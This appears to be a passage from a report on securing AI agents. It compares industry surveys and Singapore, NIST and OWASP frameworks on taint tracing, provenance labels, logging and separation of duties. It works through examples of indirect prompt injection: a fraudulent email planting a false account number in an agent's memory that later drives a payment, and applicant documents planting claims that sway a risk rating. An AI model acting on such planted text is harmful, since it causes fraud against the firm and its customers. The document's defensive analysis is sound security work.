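The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association unrelated to Singapore's cyber agency, has published several surveys on agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents one sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents. Strata Identity, which is in a similar business, sponsored a second survey, published in February. The table gives the questions as paraphrased in the published reports.

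| Question | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly can you distinguish an agent's actions from a person's? (Aembit) | 32% "very clearly" | Whose text influenced the agent |
| Can you trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator? (Aembit) | 69% agree (44% somewhat, 25% strongly) | Which email or note supplied the data |
| Could you pass a compliance audit of agent behaviour or access controls? (Strata) | 84% have doubts | Whether the problem is behaviour or access |

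The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) takes its headline from the first result, describing the remaining 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly" tell the two apart. But that group includes everyone who chose an answer weaker than "very clearly", so some of them may distinguish agents from humans reasonably well. The headline also suits the sponsor, which sells agent identities.

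The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because "context or initiator" combines two questions and a firm can agree if it can answer only the easier one. The accounts firm knows that the clerk initiated the payment, so it could agree without being able to connect the payment to the email. Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance uses a similarly narrow idea of tracing. It recommends that every meaningful action be attributable to an agent, an initiating person or system, an authorisation, and an environment with its policies, but that list omits the source of the data.

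Some firms may struggle even to identify who initiated an action. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents reported that agents use shared service accounts and 31% that agents act under a person's identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). If an agent logged in as a bank clerk and sent a payment, the bank's records might show only that the clerk had sent it. Another 18% reported using no agents, so unless they skipped the later questions, some of the answers about tracing came from respondents without agents.

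An organisation's confidence that it can see its agents is weaker evidence than a test. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* reports that in a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. Some may be confident because they looked for unknown agents and found them, but they had evidently been unaware of those agents before.

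A firm can check its own survey answer with a drill. Someone picks a payment from two weeks ago and asks a colleague who wasn't involved to find the message that supplied the account number. Whether the colleague succeeds, and how long it takes, would be better evidence of traceability than the firm's level of agreement with a survey statement.

In Baron's survey, 52% of respondents said they need real-time visibility of agents' actions to expand their use of agents safely, and 45% said they need a clearer separation between agent and human identities. When an agent misbehaves, 49% disable its identity or revoke its credentials, and 42% shut down the environment it runs in. These steps stop the agent temporarily but don't remove a false note from its memory.

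## Security frameworks: where provenance controls rank

Surveys don't rank security controls, but a firm could look to frameworks from governments and standards bodies, some of which grade the controls they list. The grades favour familiar measures. NIST's baselines for US federal systems include event logging for every system but not provenance or data labels for any, even the most sensitive. Singapore's guidance features taint tracing prominently, but mainly as a way to decide where to put other controls.

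### Taint tracing in Singapore's addendum

CSA published its addendum on agentic AI on 17 June 2026, after a consultation that ran from 22 October to 31 December 2025. It supplements CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. Taint tracing is part of the risk assessment, in which system owners map an agent's workflow to find the points an attacker could exploit.

For the accounts agent, the map might contain these routes.

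| Source | Route | Sink | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Model, memory, model | Payment | Account number must be on the verified list |
| Supplier's email | Model | Answer to the clerk | Show the sender's address |
| Supplier portal | Database, model | Payment | Account number must be on the verified list |
| Clerk's request | Model | Payment | Limit on the amount |

The first route is easy to miss when mapping one task at a time. The route of 2 March then seems to end at the memory, and the route of 16 March seems to start from it, as if the memory were an internal source. The map has to treat memory as both a sink and a source.

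The addendum gives taint tracing more weight at autonomy levels 2 and 3, where the model chooses more of the steps itself. In a fixed workflow, data can follow only the routes the designer defined. If the model can call any tool in any order, the designer should assume that anything the agent reads can reach anything it can do. An agent with three untrusted sources and four sinks has 12 pairs to review, and connecting a fourth source adds four more. The exact route matters less at these levels because the agent may take a different one each time. This favours checks at the sinks, which every route has to pass.

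CSA also uses the map to place guardrails and circuit-breakers. A guardrail checks an input, an output or an action, and a circuit-breaker halts the agent when it reaches a limit. At the accounts firm, a guardrail in front of the payment tool could reject unverified account numbers. A circuit-breaker could suspend all payments after the agent tries to pay three new accounts in a day, but it would not stop an isolated fraudulent payment.

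Logging is a separate control in the addendum (4.3). The firm needs logs as well as the map, because the map shows only that an email could influence a payment, and an investigator looking into a fraud has to know whether a particular email actually influenced one.

### Client onboarding and bought-in services

One of CSA's practical examples is automated client onboarding. Suppose a bank's agent reads an applicant's documents, writes a summary, assigns a risk rating and opens the account if the rating is low. The applicant wrote or supplied most of what the agent reads, so a sentence such as "this company has already passed enhanced checks" could pass from a document into the summary and then influence the rating.

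Tracing that route shows two places for a guardrail. The rating tool could accept sanctions check results only from the screening service, so that nothing in the applicant's documents could substitute for them. The account-opening tool could require a person's approval whenever the rating depends on a claim that appears only in the applicant's own documents. The agent needs those documents to do its job, so the simpler rule of forbidding their use wouldn't work.

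Suppose the bank buys identity checks from another company. It sends a passport scan and receives "verified" or "not verified". The bank can't see whether that company uses a language model, or whether text hidden in the scan could affect the answer. According to the addendum, taint tracing may be impractical for third-party services like this.

The cautious approach is to treat the service as a single step and give its answer the label of its least trusted input. Every scan comes from an applicant, so every answer would then be untrusted, and the bank couldn't rely on the check it bought. In practice the bank has to endorse the answer, and it should record why. A contract that requires the supplier to test for manipulated documents, keep its own records and report incidents would be a better reason than the supplier's reputation. It also helps that the answer is too short to carry injected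 instructions.

### AmCham Singapore's questions

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed the draft's taint tracing and mapped workflows in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). It asked CSA to explain which controls should detect tainted data flows, how a firm should trace them throughout a system's life, and how important these controls are within the overall security framework.

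The chamber also asked how firms could identify tainted flows without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", and wanted help defining trust and criticality, which vary with a company's industry and size. Taint tracing at design time partly addresses the concern about cost because it needs no new software. A small firm can draw the map above in an afternoon. But following a particular account number through memory two weeks later requires software, or at least a memory product that can store a note's origin.

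AmChamSG suggested using existing policies instead, such as data classification or an established trust framework that could supply "trust markers". That would save work, but most data classification schemes rate data by how confidential it is. A firm might label the fraudster's email "confidential" because it contains bank details, but the label wouldn't show whether those details were true. The firm's list of verified suppliers would be a better trust marker, because the payment tool could check an account number against it.

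Human approval drew similar questions. The draft called for "adequate human oversight", and the chamber asked what counts as adequate when a decision is irreversible and agents act quickly. It also proposed regular penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, especially after the application changes. For the accounts firm, a useful test would plant a false supplier email, wait for the agent to save it, and then request a payment in a new session, because a test within one session would miss the path that caused the fraud.

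On the question of relative importance, the June addendum refers readers to another Singapore framework.

### GovTech's ARC framework

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, bases its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) on what an agent can do. The framework separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that apply only to agents with a certain capability, and maps each risk to technical controls that should reduce it to an acceptable level.

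A control's priority therefore depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that answers questions from a fixed manual and has no long-term memory doesn't need provenance controls for memory. The accounts agent reads strangers' email, keeps notes and makes payments, so it needs controls for all three capabilities. It also needs controls for the combination, since the note leads to a financial loss only because the same agent can make payments.

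LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an outside listing of the December 2025 version of the framework (ARC), contains 46 risks and 108 controls. A firm with one agent is unlikely to introduce all 108 controls at once, so ARC also sorts them into levels 0 to 2, with 0 the most basic. A team first removes the controls for capabilities its agent lacks, then uses the levels to order the rest.

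According to GovTech's *For Governance Teams*, a central team adapts the ARC framework to the organisation's jurisdiction, industry, technology and risk appetite, in six phases over 6 to 12 months. This produces the organisation's own list of capabilities, risk register, set of controls and developer toolkit. Two organisations could therefore both follow ARC but give the same provenance control different priorities.

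For a government with dozens of agent projects, that investment makes sense, because each new project can reuse the results. A mid-sized firm can't wait a year to decide whether its agent may pay new accounts. It would do better to restrict the payment tool now and use ARC later to look for risks it has missed.

### Priority scores in the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a list of security outcomes, such as keeping logs or controlling access, that organisations use to plan their work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list to AI. NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

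The draft proposes priorities for its outcomes. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the scale as 1 for high priority, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. The word "foundational" is confusing because a manager could read a 3 as work to do last, or as work to do first because everything else depends on it.

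The scores apply to outcomes, and Covington notes that the profile points to technical papers and other guidance instead of giving specific instructions for achieving those outcomes. This makes the scores hard to use for a narrow control such as provenance. The table lists five relevant outcomes from the Cybersecurity Framework and shows how the accounts firm could satisfy each without tracing the false account number.

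| Outcome | What the Cybersecurity Framework covers | How the firm could meet it and still miss the path |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventories (ID.AM-07) | Lists of chosen types of data, with metadata | Lists the agent's memory as a store of bank details |
| Data flows (ID.AM-03) | Authorised network communication and network data flows | Draws the connections between mail server, agent and bank |
| Logging (PR.PS-04) | Log records available for continuous monitoring | Logs every tool call |
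| Monitoring (DE.CM-09) | Watching hardware, software and their data for harmful events | Watches for unusual numbers of payments |
| Access rights (PR.AA-05) | Permissions based on least privilege and separation of duties | Lets only the accounts agent use the payment tool |

The Cybersecurity Framework includes provenance among NIST's examples of how to keep a data inventory. Another example is labeling data by classification, and the types of data NIST suggests covering include financial account numbers. A firm that followed both examples for its agent's memory would have much of what the fraud investigation needed. But a firm could also meet the inventory outcome with a simple list of databases, so a high score for data inventories can't be read as a high score for provenance.

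The data-flow outcome is similarly limited because it covers networks, whereas the false account number moved from an email to a note to a payment order inside one application. A network diagram would show the agent connecting to the mail server and the bank on both days, as the firm had authorised.

The scores are provisional. Participants at a January 2026 workshop on the draft discussed the profile's stability over time, among other topics, according to NIST's report. A fixed score for an AI control can go out of date quickly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the success of attacks against the same control varied widely between models.

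NIST then scheduled online sessions so that interested organisations could test its proposed changes before the next draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay Working Session 1 Cyber AI Profile* (2026) prepared participants to discuss changes to the profile's elements and contents on 28 April, and *Discussion Essay Working Session 3 Cyber AI Profile* (2026) prepared participants to discuss usability on 12 May. Because NIST is still considering changes, a firm that copies the December scores into a long-term plan should expect to revise them.

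### What NIST's federal baselines select

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its companion, SP 800-53B (2020), lists a minimum set of controls, called a baseline, for each of three levels of US federal system: low, moderate and high impact. The level depends on whether a security failure would have limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic effects. Agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest rating determines the baseline. Private firms can use the same method voluntarily.

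If the accounts firm rated confidentiality and integrity as moderate and availability as low, it would start from the moderate baseline. The table lists the closest control for each measure, but the matches are approximate because NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general.

| Measure | Closest SP 800-53 control | Baselines that select it | Related outcome in the Cyber AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
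| Least privilege | AC-6, least privilege | Moderate, high | Access rights |
| Isolation | SC-39, process isolation | Low, moderate, high | Protection of networks and environments |
| Human approval | AC-3(2), dual authorisation | None | Access rights, through separation of duties |
| Action logging | AU-2, event logging | Low, moderate, high | Logging |
| Data provenance | SR-4, provenance | None | Data inventories, as an example |
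| Runtime labels | AC-16, security and privacy attributes | None | Data inventories, as an example |

The control in the row for runtime labels needs to be paired with AC-4, which covers rules on where information may flow. The moderate and high baselines include AC-4, but an agency can meet it with a firewall between networks, and the optional addition that bases the rules on labels is in no baseline. A system can therefore satisfy the high baseline with no way to express the rule that an account number from an unverified email must not reach the payment tool.

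AC-16 requires almost exactly what the accounts agent's memory lacked. An organisation must attach attributes to information in storage, in process or in transmission, and keep them attached. A related control, SC-16, covers attributes on information passed between systems or their components. A payments sub-agent would need these to recognise an untrusted account number. Like AC-16, SC-16 is not in any baseline.

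SR-4 is a weaker match than its name suggests. It belongs to the catalogue's supply-chain family and covers the history of systems, their components and associated data. It would fit a record of where the firm got its language model or an add-on. A firm could stretch "associated data" to include the agent's notes, but an assessor checking the usual supply-chain paperwork would have no particular reason to look at them.

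NIST intends the baselines as a starting point, and organisations may add any other control in the catalogue, so the absence of AC-16 doesn't mean that NIST considers labels useless. But raising a system's impact rating will never add labels or provenance to its minimum set, so someone has to decide to include them.

All three baselines require agencies to protect audit records, but only the high baseline adds the cryptographic protection that makes logs tamper-evident. The accounts firm, at moderate impact, could follow its baseline and still have a log that an insider with enough access could rewrite unnoticed.

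The moderate baseline does include a control, separation of duties (AC-5), that could have stopped the fraud without labels. It divides a sensitive process among different people or roles. In most accounts departments, the person who changes a supplier's bank details can't also release a payment to the new account. The accounts agent did both, because its memory served as an unofficial supplier list. If the firm had applied the rule to the agent as it would to an employee, the agent could not have paid an account number taken from its own notes. Many organisations already have this rule for their staff, so extending it to an agent should be easier than introducing runtime labels.

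### Overlays for agents

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 controls to a particular technology or setting and can add controls that the baselines leave out. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The overlays were still in development when NIST gave an update at the January 2026 workshop.

The agent overlays are the obvious place for NIST to add AC-16 and SC-16. An overlay could also specify what the attributes should contain, since otherwise an agency could satisfy AC-16 with confidentiality labels alone. A useful overlay for agents with memory would require each note to have an integrity label and a reference to its source, and require the memory to return both whenever the agent retrieves the note.

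NIST would have to decide how widely to apply such a requirement. An agent that only drafts replies for a person to check would gain little from labels on every stored sentence. The requirement makes more sense for agents that combine outside text, long-term memory and consequential actions. Impact ratings don't separate these two kinds of agent, because a drafting assistant may handle highly confidential data, which would put it in the high baseline. An overlay that also accounted for the agent's capabilities, as ARC does, would be more precise.

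### Why the levels do not convert into one ranking

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has its own three-level scale in the AI Security Verification Standard. The standard lists requirements that a tester can check, including some for agents, memory and logging. Level 1 requirements cover the essentials, and level 3 requirements cover what a system needs when its owner wants the strongest assurance.

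OWASP's levels describe the depth of protection a system needs, so they don't set the order of work for every system. A team building an agent to move large sums might need to meet a level 3 requirement before launch, while the owner of a meeting-notes assistant might never need to. In the Cyber AI Profile, by contrast, the number 1 marks a proposed first priority. NIST's baselines measure the harm a failure could cause, and ARC combines an agent's capabilities with the level of each control. None of the four measures technical maturity, so a firm has to look elsewhere for that, for instance at Perplexity's filing to NIST.

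An older edition of SP 800-53 shows how far two of these measures can differ. NIST assigned controls to baselines by system impact and also gave each control in them a priority code for the order of implementation. AC-4, on information flow, was in the first group to implement, but only the moderate and high baselines included it. All three baselines included AU-11, on how long to keep audit records, even though it was in the last group. NIST dropped the codes in the current edition, published in 2020.

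A firm that averaged its scores from several frameworks would therefore be combining scores that measure different things. It could instead use ARC to find the controls that its agent's capabilities require, the baselines to check for ordinary measures it has overlooked, and OWASP's requirements to test what it has built. Law can override all of these frameworks. For example, an agent that decides welfare claims may fall under the EU's logging duties regardless of how a voluntary framework ranks logging.

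These scales are based on expert judgement, consultation and experience with earlier systems, not on measured reductions in attacks. That is reasonable for a new technology, but it means that a low or missing grade for runtime labels is only weak evidence that they don't work, and better evidence that few organisations have had to use them yet.
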